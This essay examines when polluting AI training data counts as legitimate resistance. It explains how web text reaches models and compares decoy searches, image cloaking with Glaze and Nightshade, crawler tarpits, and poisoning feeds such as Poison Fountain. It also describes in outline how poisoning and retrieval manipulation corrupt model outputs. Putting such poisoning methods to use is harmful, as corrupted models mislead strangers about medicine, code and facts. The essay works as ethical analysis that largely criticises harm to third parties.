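# When Is Deliberately Polluting AI Training Data Legitimate Resistance?

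## What polluting training data means and who does it

Data pollution is the deliberate addition of misleading or useless material to data that someone else collects. AI models learn from text, code, images and records of behaviour, known as training data, and developers copy much of it from the public web. Some of the people whose work or behaviour is collected have started to pollute this data. Some artists alter their pictures before posting them, some site owners feed junk to the programs that copy their pages, and a few campaigners try to make the models worse.

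Press coverage tends to treat all data pollution as the same. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, for example, groups together artists who alter their own images, people who want to flood the internet with misleading text, and attackers who plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. These acts harm different people in different ways, but the differences are hard to see without knowing how developers use web pages to train models.

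### From web page to model

Data collection starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk. The big AI companies run their own. Many developers also use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a small text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of the site. Common Crawl's crawler follows these instructions, but the file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it.

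Common Crawl archives the pages its crawler fetches and does not change those copies, even if a page's owner later corrects or deletes the original.

Developers then discard most of the archive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, reports that the developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages cluttered with symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After a last round of selection, 3.15 billion web pages went into the training mix, about one for every eighty original documents. A distinct page has a better chance than that of being kept, because many of the discarded documents were copies of pages the crawler had already fetched in earlier months.

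Engineers call this series of filters a curation pipeline. Most of its rules concern a page's form, which matters to anyone who wants to pollute training data or prevent it. A computer can measure length, repetition and language across billions of pages with little computation, but it cannot check truth that easily.

Training is the last step. The model predicts each small fragment of the selected text from the fragments before it, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. For *Olmo 3*, the text came to 5.9 trillion fragments. The model doesn't store pages as separate entries, so no one can later look up a page and delete it.

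Images are collected in a similar way. *LAION-5B* (2022) built a very large public collection of training images by searching Common Crawl's records for images with alt text, the short description a web page shows if a picture fails to load. It downloaded the images, dropped the tiny and suspect ones, and used a model called CLIP to score how well each picture matched its description. English pairs that scored below 0.28 were removed. This filtering cut about 90% of the pairs and left some 5.85 billion, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). An image generator trained on such a collection learns to connect words with visual features, such as an artist's name with a kind of brushwork. Artists who alter their pictures are trying to break that connection.

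### Training and live search

Chatbots also take in web pages through web search, which has little to do with training. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* explains that chatbot makers have added search to get around the limits of fixed training data. When a user asks a question, the chatbot looks up pages and builds its answer from them, which engineers call retrieval.

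OpenAI and Anthropic use separate bots for training, search and user requests. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search results, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner can therefore refuse training and still appear in AI search results. The separation isn't complete, however. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. It also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits triggered by a user.

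Polluting what a search tool reads is easy and quick. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on his own website, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating it, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Developers don't retrain large models overnight, so the speed strongly suggests that the tools retrieved the page from the web rather than learning it in training. Pages take longer to affect a model through training. The newest web pages in the *Olmo 3* pool date from the end of December 2024, and the report on the finished model came out a year later.

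The people involved differ too. Germain found companies planting flattering pages about their own products, some of them medical or financial, because a recommendation from a chatbot brings in customers. Hardly anybody would call this marketing resistance. But people who post false pages to mislead search tools cannot be sure of keeping them out of training data, because the pages may be in a public archive the next month and in somebody's training data the year after.

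### Four practices under one name

The practices that go by the name of "poisoning AI" come apart once one asks what the false material is meant to spoil.

Sometimes the polluted data is a company's profile of one person. This is often called obfuscation, a term whose usual definition comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and her co-author Finn Brunton. As Nissenbaum restates it in *Ethical Obfuscation*, a 2025 keynote abstract, it means producing misleading, ambiguous or false data "in an effort to evade, distract, or confuse". TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends search engines a stream of invented queries so that the user's real ones are hard to pick out. AdNauseam, from the same circle, blocks advertisements and also simulates clicks on them. Both tools produce false data only about the user, but AdNauseam's clicks are meant to hurt the advertising business as well as protect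 the user. *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, a paper by AdNauseam's makers, says one purpose of the clicks is to "diminish the value of aggregated tracking data".

Cloaking protects a person's own work. The artist uses software to alter a picture in ways people barely notice but that cause a model trained on it to learn the wrong thing. Glaze is the best-known cloaking tool, and artists' fear of style mimicry is a large part of the demand for it. Its successor, Nightshade, is harder to classify because it also alters the artist's own images but has the effect of data poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier research, that fewer than 100 Nightshade images can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a particular prompt. Anyone who later types that prompt gets the damaged result, including people who never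 copied anybody's style.

A tarpit targets the crawler by answering each request with a generated page full of links to more generated pages. A crawler without sensible limits keeps following them, and its operator pays for the wasted bandwidth and computing. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes two uses for one such tool, Nepenthes. Site owners can guard their own content with it, or set it up "offensively" as a trap for crawlers that would otherwise have had no reason to come. The stated purpose of a similar tool, Iocaine, changed between versions. The documentation for *iocaine 1.1.0* disclaims any attempt to slow crawlers down and calls the program "purely about generating garbage", while *iocaine 3.5.1* presents it as a defence against the load that unwanted scrapers put on a server.

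Data poisoning in the strict sense aims to change what the model learns, and so the answers it gives to everyone. Poison Fountain is the clearest example in use. It supplies an endless stream of generated text and code containing errors, which site owners pass on to visiting crawlers, and its makers say openly that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its output reads like ordinary documentation and code, because poison has to look worth keeping, whereas a tarpit's output is mostly obviously worthless. Zhang and colleagues use terms from computer security to distinguish tarpits, which attack availability (here the crawler's time and bandwidth), from poisoning, which attacks integrity (the soundness of the data).

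### Twenty years of tools

The oldest of these tools had nothing to do with chatbots. *How to Obfuscate*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, describes TrackMeNot as partly a response to the US Department of Justice's request for Google's search logs. The extension's first version came out in August 2006, just after the internet company AOL disclosed the search queries of 650,000 users, according to a later paper, *TrackMeNot* (2011). Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted more than 350,000 downloads. AdNauseam followed in 2014. Both are still available, with modest numbers of users. In May 2026, Mozilla's add-on pages listed 13,096 Firefox users for *TrackMeNot* (Howe, Nissenbaum and Janoss) and 70,096 for *AdNauseam* (Howe).

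Artists began polluting training data in response to image generators. Zhang and colleagues say Glaze was released in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. Nepenthes and Iocaine, two tools for site owners, followed in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues date Poison Fountain to December 2025, but *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) said on 12 January that it had launched the week before. Landymore also reports that an unnamed member of the project told *The Register* that its members work for major American AI companies. By March 2026 there was also Miasma, a tool that forwards crawlers to the Poison Fountain feed.

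Those dates suggest a shift from hiding oneself to damaging AI models. This is true of the newest tools, but much less true of what people discuss. In a study published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts across 25 Reddit communities that proposed or seriously discussed some action against AI. Only 151 of them, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning. The study classifies most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking, and if all 465 mentions of the tool counted as poisoning instead, the share could rise to a little under a fifth. Most of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits discussed the tools without urging anyone to use them. Nobody has a good count of how many people poison data.

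### Four cases

Real tools mix motives and methods, so it helps to have simpler cases in which each feature stands alone.

In Case A, which is modeled on TrackMeNot, a person's browser sends decoy searches because she wants the search company to know less about her. She falsifies only her own record. The company may well use search records to train systems that predict what people want, so the decoys can end up in training data as a side effect.

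In Case B, an artist cloaks her own pictures before posting them. She owns the pictures, and viewers see more or less what she painted. A developer who leaves them alone loses nothing. If a developer does take them, how far the effect spreads depends a good deal on whether she used a tool like Glaze or one like Nightshade.

In case C, a site owner serves junk only to crawlers that ignore a stated refusal. The owner can state the refusal by naming a company's training crawler in robots.txt, and since 30 October 2026 Anthropic has also honoured a general machine-readable signal for "no AI training". A crawler that respects the refusal never receives the junk, and human visitors see the normal site. The early Iocaine documentation describes a similar but less strict set-up, which serves ordinary pages to people and garbage to AI crawlers, whether or not those crawlers have ignored a refusal.

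In case D, a campaigner posts false facts or faulty code in places that people read and models train on, such as a forum, an encyclopedia or a public code library. Poison Fountain asks site owners to hide its links in their pages, which keeps most human readers away. Slopinator is closer to case D because it uploads poisoned code to GitHub, where programmers share and copy each other's work. The campaigner in case D may have the same grievance as the artist in case B and may be just as powerless against the companies, but a stranger looking for a drug dose or working code can come across the falsehood without using AI.

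In all four cases, the person acting has less power than the company they are acting against. A search engine can log every query, and a developer can copy a life's work in seconds, but the people affected can rarely see what happened to their data or work, let alone reverse it. Which of these four things, if any, may they do, and under what conditions?

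## The obfuscation test: when noise against data collectors is justified

The most developed defence of case A, in which a person's browser sends decoy searches, comes from Brunton and Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (2015). Nissenbaum had helped to create TrackMeNot, and after a lecture on it a woman in the audience said that the praise of deceit deeply troubled her. It didn't seem right to her to send a search engine queries that nobody meant. The objection worried Brunton and Nissenbaum, who had thought they held the moral high ground. They came to accept that obfuscators need an ethical defence that fits their society's political values, even if the method works and nothing else does.

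### Why people can't simply refuse

The argument starts from two inequalities, of power and of knowledge. People have to give up data to take a train, make a phone call or use the software their job requires, and they have little say in what happens to it afterwards. The organisations that hold the data can then refuse them a loan, a flat or a job. People also know very little about these organisations. Someone who notices a security camera in a hallway knows she doesn't know how long its operator keeps the recordings, but it may never occur to her that software could match a recording's time code to a card payment and so identify her. Companies sell records on, and later software may make it possible to learn more from details that seemed harmless when she gave them up. Even the people who act on a prediction sometimes can't explain it, because the program that produced it used thousands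 of variables.

Data collection also moves risk from one party to another. A business that studies its customers' records loses less money on bad credit, while the customers take on new risks, such as identity theft if a contractor is careless with their records. Brunton and Nissenbaum therefore distrust any claim that more data "reduces risk" unless it is clear whose risk is reduced.

They argue that her choice to opt out exists mostly in theory. Refusing would mean prepaid phones or the few pay phones left, a narrow range of jobs, and little access to credit or insurance. An earlier paper of theirs, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, says refusal "is not a practical option". They also doubt the other remedies. Companies profit from personal data and fear losing ground to competitors if they hold back. Legislation is slow, and well-funded opponents resist it. Encryption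 works very well where it fits, but a search engine has to read a query to answer it. They see obfuscation as an option where these remedies fall short, and call it a weapon of the weak, a term they borrow from the political scientist James C. Scott.

In "Hiding in Plain Sight," his 2018 review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Neil Chilson points out that losing a lot by refusing is the same thing as gaining a lot by taking part. He also objects that the book treats commercial and political surveillance alike: "Targeted advertising is not targeted killing." Both points have some force, since Netflix's guess that somebody likes romantic comedies poses little threat to her, and a bargain may be good even if people lose a lot by refusing it. But it may also be unfair if one side writes the terms and the other can't find out what it is giving up, which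 is Brunton and Nissenbaum's complaint.

Some critics doubt that obfuscators are weak. Doyle (2018), in *Privacy, obfuscation, and propertization*, expects them to be highly educated and reasonably well off on average. Ethan Zuckerman, who moderated a discussion with Nissenbaum at MIT in 2014, remarked that a tenured professor is nowhere near as powerless as the Malaysian peasants Scott studied. Chilson thinks the famous and powerful may gain the most from obfuscation, because ordinary people are already protected by their obscurity. Brunton and Nissenbaum anticipated much of this. They say they are not drawing a simple comparison with Scott's peasants, and they accept that powerful people obfuscate too, though people with good lawyers and secure phone lines have less need to. They mean that obfuscators are weak relative to the data collector. That is a fair answer, but it gives an obfuscator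 no reason to assume that everyone her noise might harm is stronger than she is.

### Dishonesty, waste, free riding and pollution

Brunton and Nissenbaum don't deny that obfuscators mislead. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and anyone who agrees with him has to reject obfuscation altogether. Most people accept a lie that prevents serious harm or is told under duress, so for them the ethics of obfuscation depend largely on its purpose. Few people would object to Allied bomber crews in the Second World War dropping strips of foil-backed paper to fill enemy radar screens with false aircraft. In a talk that Zuckerman reports, Nissenbaum described a bank robber in Washington State who used a similar method for theft. He placed a fake job advert that brought a dozen men to the scene in the same outfit as his own, and he got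 away in the crowd. Brunton and Nissenbaum conclude that a legitimate end is necessary for ethical obfuscation but not sufficient, so a person with a good cause still has to answer the remaining charges.

Critics call fake queries wasteful because they use bandwidth, electricity and the search company's servers. TrackMeNot's traffic is tiny next to online video, but Brunton and Nissenbaum admit that small uses can still be wasteful. A dripping tap uses less water than a daily shower, but the drip serves no purpose. Whether something is wasteful therefore depends on its purpose, and they think protecting a person from profiling is worth the bandwidth. Nobody complains when a user types a frivolous search for "ninja turtle", and in their view the decoys differ because they work against Google's interests. But if the noise overwhelms a system, it becomes a denial-of-service attack, which they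 would find hard to justify unless the target's conduct were oppressive, domineering or clearly unfair.

Chilson replies that the servers belong to somebody, and that law and custom let the owner decide what wastes them. He says obfuscators will have a hard time if they first need to rewrite American property law. Brunton and Nissenbaum respond that the extent of those rights over data and its uses is what's in dispute. In any case, property can't be the whole answer here. Google invites the public to search for anything, and a modest number of decoy searches uses little server time. Google does lose knowledge of the user, but owning the servers doesn't obviously entitle it to that knowledge.

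Obfuscators may be free riding on a service by using it without providing their data, or on other users by sheltering behind those who do provide theirs. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether the tool is freely available to everyone and whether people who don't use it are left no worse off. If the answer to both is yes, they see no wrong. A secret method that leaves others no worse off may be excusable, and a method that disadvantages non-users may be justified if anyone can adopt it. The hardest case is a secret method that makes other people worse off, but even there they would put much of the blame on the collector. They suggest that when a predator catches the slowest animal in the herd, the faster ones aren't responsible for the death. They also don't think the company can complain of getting too little data, since it set the terms of its "free" service by itself and left open how much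 data users would provide.

Doyle thinks this is too quick. He argues that Brunton and Nissenbaum don't know how much obfuscation harms everyone else, and he suspects that obfuscators enjoy a free internet only because more naive people keep surrendering their data. Chilson thinks Brunton and Nissenbaum ask the wrong question. In economics, free riding is a problem because if everybody does it, the service shrinks or disappears and all its users are worse off. *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, written by AdNauseam's makers, argues that advertising matched to the page, with no tracking of the reader, can pay for free content as it did in the past. That would answer Chilson if such advertising brought in enough money, but the paper doesn't show that it would. Still, asking what would happen if everybody obfuscated is better than asking whether obfuscators have harmed anyone directly, because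 a tool that is open to everyone might one day have many users.

The last charge against obfuscation is that it pollutes data. The environmental comparison is misleading because people agree that rivers should be clean but not that advertising databases should be accurate. Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that polluting data is unethical only when ethics requires that particular data to be sound. Critics must show that a database's accuracy is worth protecting and matters more than whatever the obfuscator is trying to protect, not just that the database has become less accurate. Where the public has a genuine interest in the data, the obfuscator must instead justify polluting it.

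They also rank the kinds of damage. Noise that spoils only the obfuscator's own data trail raises the fewest problems. Noise that affects other people in the data raises more, and noise that interferes with the whole system raises the most.

AdNauseam moves up that scale because its makers want the fake clicks to spoil the trackers' aggregate data as well as the user's own profile. They draw on the political scientist Priscilla Regan's idea that privacy is partly a collective good, like clean air. In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, they reject the charge of click fraud, arguing that AdNauseam's users, unlike fraudsters, don't click to make money. By default, the tool also leaves alone the ads on sites that formally commit to respecting "Do Not Track" requests.

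Zuckerman saw a cost they had not dealt with. Advertising networks are good at filtering out clicks that look automated, so a small publisher whose readers use AdNauseam may earn nothing from them, and may lose advertisers who think the site is full of bots. When he put this to Nissenbaum, using his own non-profit as the example, she quipped, "Serves you right for working with those tracking-centric companies." If the networks don't filter the clicks, advertisers may pay for clicks that no interested person made. Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling* reports tests in which Google let most of them through. Either way, someone other than the tracker bears part of the cost. Nissenbaum's quip implies that publishers share the blame for tracking and so may fairly bear some of the cost. That may be true, but it needs an argument, which the quip doesn't provide,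 that publishers are liable, meaning that by their own conduct they have lost their right not to be harmed.

### The political questions

Ethical argument may still fail to settle the dispute between a collector who wants the data and a user who wants to be left alone. In that case, Brunton and Nissenbaum treat it as a political question about how a decent society should distribute power and goods.

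They begin with proportionality, the requirement that the means not be excessive for the end, and apply it to both sides. A search company may reasonably keep queries for a while to improve its results, and perhaps to match advertisements to them. They consider it wildly disproportionate to keep those queries indefinitely and combine them with everything else a person does online, just to sell advertising a little more efficiently. The obfuscator may send enough noise to foil a profile, but not so much that the search engine stops working. Users of TrackMeNot and AdNauseam can meet this requirement in practice because both tools let them adjust the amount of noise.

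She should also check whether something less harmful would work as well, a requirement philosophers usually call necessity. In 2015 Brunton and Nissenbaum saw little hope of that. Industry self-regulation had failed, privacy policies were incomprehensible, and by most accounts the advertising industry had sabotaged efforts to agree on a Do Not Track standard. In *Privacy's Trust Gap* (2017), Richards and Hartzog thought this too gloomy because they saw substantial evidence that campaigns for privacy rights can succeed. They called obfuscation a "second-best" privacy that feeds bad data into the system and breeds distrust, even in relationships that might have been repaired. Brunton and Nissenbaum never offered it as a substitute for law, so the two sides disagree largely about facts, namely how well the law works, for whom, and how soon. A decoy that was justified in the United States in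 2015 might not be justified somewhere with strong and well-enforced privacy rules.

They turn to the political philosopher John Rawls for the conflicts of interest that remain. His principle of basic liberties creates a presumption against any obfuscation that violates other people's rights of property, security or autonomy. The obfuscator can overcome it only with a claim at least as weighty, such as her own autonomy or freedom of speech. They say this easily rules out obfuscation by criminals to hide their attacks. Doyle raises a harder case, the Silk Road, an online market for drugs and weapons whose operators hid behind Tor, a network that conceals users by passing their traffic through one another's machines. The drug dealers are easy to condemn, but the same crowd of users also hides dissidents, and the principle doesn't settle how much cover for crime a privacy tool may provide. Doyle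 doesn't conclude that such tools are always wrong or should be illegal.

Where neither side has a clear ethical advantage, Brunton and Nissenbaum apply maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst-off group does best. (Rawls called his own rule about fair distribution the difference principle.) Suppose a ban on decoy searches leaves the search company with a score of 10 and its users with 2, while permission leaves the company with 7 and the users with 4. Permission lowers the total from 12 to 11, but maximin favours it because the worst-off group has 4 instead of 2. If permission instead helps only the users who send decoys and pushes everyone else down to 1, maximin favours the ban. Doyle's complaint about unknown costs to non-users is therefore central to the argument, since a loss to some third group can reverse the result.

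Brunton and Nissenbaum reach their own result by counting people who lack knowledge of, and power over, their data among the less well off. That is a reasonable extension of Rawls, but maximin ranks social policies, so it can support a society's decision to tolerate obfuscation without proving that everyone who obfuscates acts well. Chilson also has a point when he calls the analysis skeletal, because Rawls's theory is compatible with many systems of property rights. He finds it unsatisfactory to make the ethics of a tool for the politically weak depend on political reforms they can't bring about.

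Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as non-domination supports a different argument. On this view, people are unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave whose master is kind. A person profiled by a company can therefore have a complaint even if the company has never misused her profile. It is enough that the company could use the profile to decide what she may have or where she may go, on grounds she can't understand and with nothing forcing it to consider her interests. In her MIT talk, Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer and called this condition "data tyranny". Decoys don't remove the company's power, but they make the profile less useful for exercising it.

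*Radical Philosophy*'s review of the book, *Remain in light*, describes the appeal to Rawls as neat but finds Pettit's idea more insightful. That seems right for case A, because the argument from domination doesn't depend on whether the person sending decoys is poor, so it avoids the question of whether people who install browser extensions are among society's worst off. The reviewer also thinks that Brunton and Nissenbaum treat data too much as a possession for two sides to fight over. The review argues that before companies can trade information about people, they have to turn people's relationships and preferences into something countable and exchangeable, which diminishes their individuality. Someone who sends nonsense to a profiling system may be refusing that treatment, which would give her a reason to send it even if the company filters it out.

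### Data that other people need

Brunton and Nissenbaum say the toughest challenge may be data that benefits people beyond those it describes. Their example is a population health database. A person who enters false information may protect herself while making the database less useful for everybody's health. The problem is especially serious for rare diseases, because a study of few people gains a lot from each additional accurate record.

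They accept that people may owe something here, much as citizens owe taxes, but not without limit. It matters whether the data really serves the public and how much each person has to give. If the state or a company forces people to contribute, it should at least assure them about how it will use and secure the information and where the information will go. It also matters how the burdens are distributed. They cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who warned after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that when "we" trade some liberty for security, particular groups may lose most of the liberty while others enjoy the security. They see a similar pattern in online tracking, where everyone contributes data, supposedly to reduce the risk of wasted advertising, and the gains go mainly to the advertising networks.

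The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't distinguish withholding data from falsifying it. A patient who doesn't trust a health database can decline to join it, if the law lets her. The database then has one record fewer, and the rest are still true. If she joins and lies, researchers may draw wrong conclusions about other patients. So where people can really refuse, the test's demand for less harmful means should count heavily against false entries. Brunton and Nissenbaum say people lack that option in commercial data collection, and their defence of noise is strongest where this is true.

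Obfuscation can also harm the people who use it. Chilson asks what would happen if an entire ethnic group obfuscated its census forms. Officials would plan services using inaccurate data about that group. He compares this to the "data deserts" that academics have begun to study, which are populations that take little part in the data economy and may miss its social benefits.

### Decoy searches under the test

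Case A does well on most of this test. The woman wants to stop a company from building a record of what she is curious about, which is a legitimate end, and the company is the only party she deceives. TrackMeNot is free to anyone who wants it. According to Zuckerman's account of the MIT talk, it had about 40,000 regular users in 2014, and it apparently made its queries from fragments of newspaper articles. These queries are false only as a record of what she wanted to know, so they don't give other users false information about medicine or history.

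The decoys probably leave other people no worse off, though Doyle is right that nobody has shown this. A search engine can still sell advertising against the words in a query, so a few decoys are unlikely to endanger the service. If the company trains a system on its logs, the system may learn a slightly distorted picture of what people search for. That matters little when the system chooses advertisements, but it would matter more if health officials used the same logs to spot an outbreak. She would then have a reason to keep medical terms out of her decoys.

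The weak point in Nissenbaum's argument is whether obfuscation is necessary. *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, by Nissenbaum and AdNauseam's other makers, concedes that people who dislike being tracked can switch to a search engine that doesn't track them, such as DuckDuckGo. It finds no comparable way to avoid advertising surveillance without giving up the web, and suggests that obfuscation may therefore be even more legitimate against advertisers than against search engines. AdNauseam's users thus have fewer alternatives than TrackMeNot's, but their tool does more harm to third parties.

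Case A passes the test if the noise stays modest and the non-tracking search engines don't meet her needs. She might need a service that only the tracking company offers, or have to use the search engine her employer has chosen. Someone who could easily switch has a weaker justification, although she does so little harm that it is hard to judge her harshly.

### When the target is a general model

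Obfuscation in the original sense can still protect people who type their worries into chatbots. *PromptPET* (2026) describes a tool that disguises sensitive details in a prompt before the chatbot's operator sees them. In one mode, it keeps the true detail and adds a plausible false one. If the user asks about finding a therapist, the tool adds a request about a dentist. The chatbot answers both, and the tool removes the answer about the dentist. The operator can't tell which kind of care the user needs. The noise requires some extra computing but otherwise works like a TrackMeNot decoy, so the test applies to it with little change.

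Much less of the test carries over to case D, in which a campaigner posts false facts or faulty code for models to learn from. The developer of a general model mainly wants it to learn language and facts from billions of pages. A false statement about a drug dose conceals nothing about the person who posted it, and it doesn't remove her writing from the training data. She therefore can't use the justification that supports case A, that she is hiding from someone who watches her. Brunton and Nissenbaum count protest among the goals of obfuscation, and a campaigner might also hope to win better terms for writers or to slow down a technology she thinks dangerous, but she has to defend any such purpose on its own merits.

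If the noise works, it also harms people who ask the model about that drug, and they never agreed to take part in the dispute. Brunton and Nissenbaum's second question about free riding is whether non-users are left no worse off, and here the answer is no. In their ranking of damage, the campaigner has gone from spoiling only her own data trail to affecting other people, and if she succeeds on a large scale, she impairs the whole system.

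Someone who pollutes training data also has a much harder time arguing that nobody needs the data to be sound than someone who pollutes an advertising profile. Few people outside the advertising business suffer if a profile is wrong. But a general model may answer questions about medicines or write code that a hospital runs, and its users have an interest in its accuracy even if the developer took the training data unfairly. The public may therefore have a good claim to the data when the developer has a poor one. Under Brunton and Nissenbaum's own rule, the person who pollutes the data then bears the burden of justification.

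Their political arguments may even count against her. Maximin favours whoever ends up worst off, and that could be someone who relies on a free chatbot because they can't afford a doctor or a lawyer. Pettit's objection to arbitrary power applies on a small scale to anyone who tries to change what strangers will read without having to consider their interests. Brin (2015), in *Obfuscation*, accused Brunton and Nissenbaum, who wrote the book, of wanting to burn the commons to the ground so that the smoke gets in the eyes of the powerful. The accusation wildly exaggerated what decoy searches do, but it is closer to the truth for false statements on pages that everybody reads.

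This doesn't rule out every attempt to affect a general model. An artist who cloaks her own pictures, as in case B, is still hiding features of her own style that a model would otherwise copy. If the cloaking changes only how the model imitates her style, her position is close to that of the woman with the decoy searches. If it also spoils results for people who never asked for her style, she owes them an explanation, as the campaigner does.

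Nissenbaum returned to obfuscation in December 2025, in a keynote at the NeurIPS workshop *Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025). Looking back over twenty years, she proposed to explain why she and her colleagues had chosen their designs over others that were "possibly, more effective". She then asked whether generative AI offers new chances to repeat the ethical and practical successes of the earlier tools while reducing their limitations. Her abstract describes greatly intensified threats to privacy, so her question is about protecting people from AI systems that learn about them. It doesn't extend the old defence of obfuscation to making models worse for everyone.

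Tramèr's invited talk at the same workshop, *When everyone attacks* (2025), examined why popular tools for collective defence against AI fail to deliver on their promises. He suggested that people might instead use AI that represents their interests and mediates between them and digital content. If somebody builds a working intermediary of this kind, some uses of noise will become harder to justify, because Brunton and Nissenbaum expect an obfuscator to use a means with fewer drawbacks when one is readily available.

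## Everyday resistance, disobedience and bargaining with data

Brunton and Nissenbaum called obfuscation a weapon of the weak, a phrase they borrowed from a study of Malaysian rice farmers. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott described a village of about seventy households where he did fieldwork between 1978 and 1980, and which he gave the pseudonym Sedaka. Its farmers had begun growing two crops of rice a year in 1972, and the rich had become richer while the poor stayed poor or became poorer. Combine-harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers.

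### Resistance in Sedaka

Instead of rebelling, the poor of the village used what Scott calls the "ordinary weapons of relatively powerless groups", such as foot-dragging (working slowly or badly while seeming to obey), pilfering, feigned ignorance, slander and sabotage. They stayed polite in public. Neighbours respectfully addressed the rich man Scott lodged with as "Pak Haji", but behind his back they called him Kadir Ceti, after a caste of moneylenders. Scott uses "hidden transcript" to mean what subordinate people say when their superiors can't hear them.

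The closest thing in Scott's work to data pollution is the way rice farmers paid the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the harvest. *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) explains that the authorities took over the tithe from 1960 and ordered farmers to register their land and yields. Some farmers refused to register. Others declared too little land, or delivered less rice than even their false declarations called for. They delivered their worst rice, sometimes damp or sprouting, sometimes bulked out with straw and stones. In a local sample that Scott thought representative, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required. The farmers didn't riot or petition, and the tithe officially remained in force.

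Scott thinks this was rational. Open protest gives the authorities leaders to arrest and an organisation to ban, whereas thousands of farmers who each hand over a bad sack of rice give them little to attack. Someone who makes no open claim can also back down. A tenant who is behind with the rent is in less trouble than one who owes the same amount and says the land is his. In the harshest cases open defiance meant death, as it did for rebelling slaves in the American South. Small evasions can also add up. Scott credits the hoarding and under-reporting of Chinese peasants with helping to force the farm reforms of 1978. But he doesn't claim that such methods always work. Soviet peasants used similar ones around 1930, and Stalin responded with forced collectivisation, which by a conservative estimate killed ten million people.

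In Sedaka, Scott also found less dramatic reasons why people rarely protested together openly. Landowners changed or ended tenancies a few at a time, so there were never many victims at once. They also profited more from replacing the poor than from exploiting them. Once a farmer hired a combine-harvester, he had only the machine's broker to pay, so labourers could no longer bargain with him over wages.

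None of this shows that the villagers were right. Scholars at the time mostly studied rebellions and organised movements, and Scott wanted to persuade them that quiet evasion was politics too. In a review of the book, Lahusen describes this as a plea to broaden the usual meaning of resistance. Scott's own list of everyday resistance includes arson and secret murder, and he says that landowners who bribe officials to escape a land reform fit the pattern as well as peasants do. Calling an act everyday resistance therefore describes how a weaker party opposes a stronger one, but doesn't justify the act.

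The villagers based their defence on the tithe's faults. Businessmen, officials and landlords who didn't farm escaped it, the collectors weighed and credited the grain irregularly, and none of it had ever come back to the village for poor relief. Most villagers still gave rice voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. Scott takes this as evidence that they resented how unjustly the state took the grain more than they resented losing it.

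In a footnote, Scott says that a poor man who ploughs into another poor man's field, or secretly harvests his grain, is "surviving at his neighbor's expense", which Scott doesn't count as class resistance. Putting stones in the tithe rice did count, because none of that rice came back to the poor. Bad training data, however, may well reach the poor through a chatbot's answers.

### Who is weak in Scott's sense?

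Brunton and Nissenbaum rejected a one-to-one comparison between people who obfuscate and Malaysian peasants, but later theorists make a looser comparison easier. In *Everyday Resistance*, Stellan Vinthagen and Anna Johansson (2013) treat everyday resistance as something people do with or without a political intention, whereas Scott's definition required intention. They also stress that the same person may be subordinate in one relationship and dominant in another. Someone who pollutes data may therefore have little power against the company but still have power over the people who will rely on its product.

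Gig workers come closest to the farmers of Sedaka. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites Uber and Lyft drivers who gave false information about their availability. A driver depends on the company for her income, an algorithm sets the terms of her work, and she may lose her account if she makes trouble. She gives false information to the company that controls her pay, much as the farmers gave bad rice to the tithe collector. How weak she is depends partly on where she lives. Spain's Riders Law, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), entitles workers' representatives to information about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

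Artists can usually denounce or sue AI companies without fearing for their safety, so they lack the reason for secrecy that mattered most to Scott. They are weak in a different way, because no company needs any one of them enough to negotiate. Some creative workers have got round this by organising. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* recounts that the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement bars companies from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. An illustrator who sells single commissions has no comparable agreement. If she cloaks her pictures with Glaze, the alterations have to be hard to see so that the pictures still look right, but she can tell everyone that she uses it, and many artists do.

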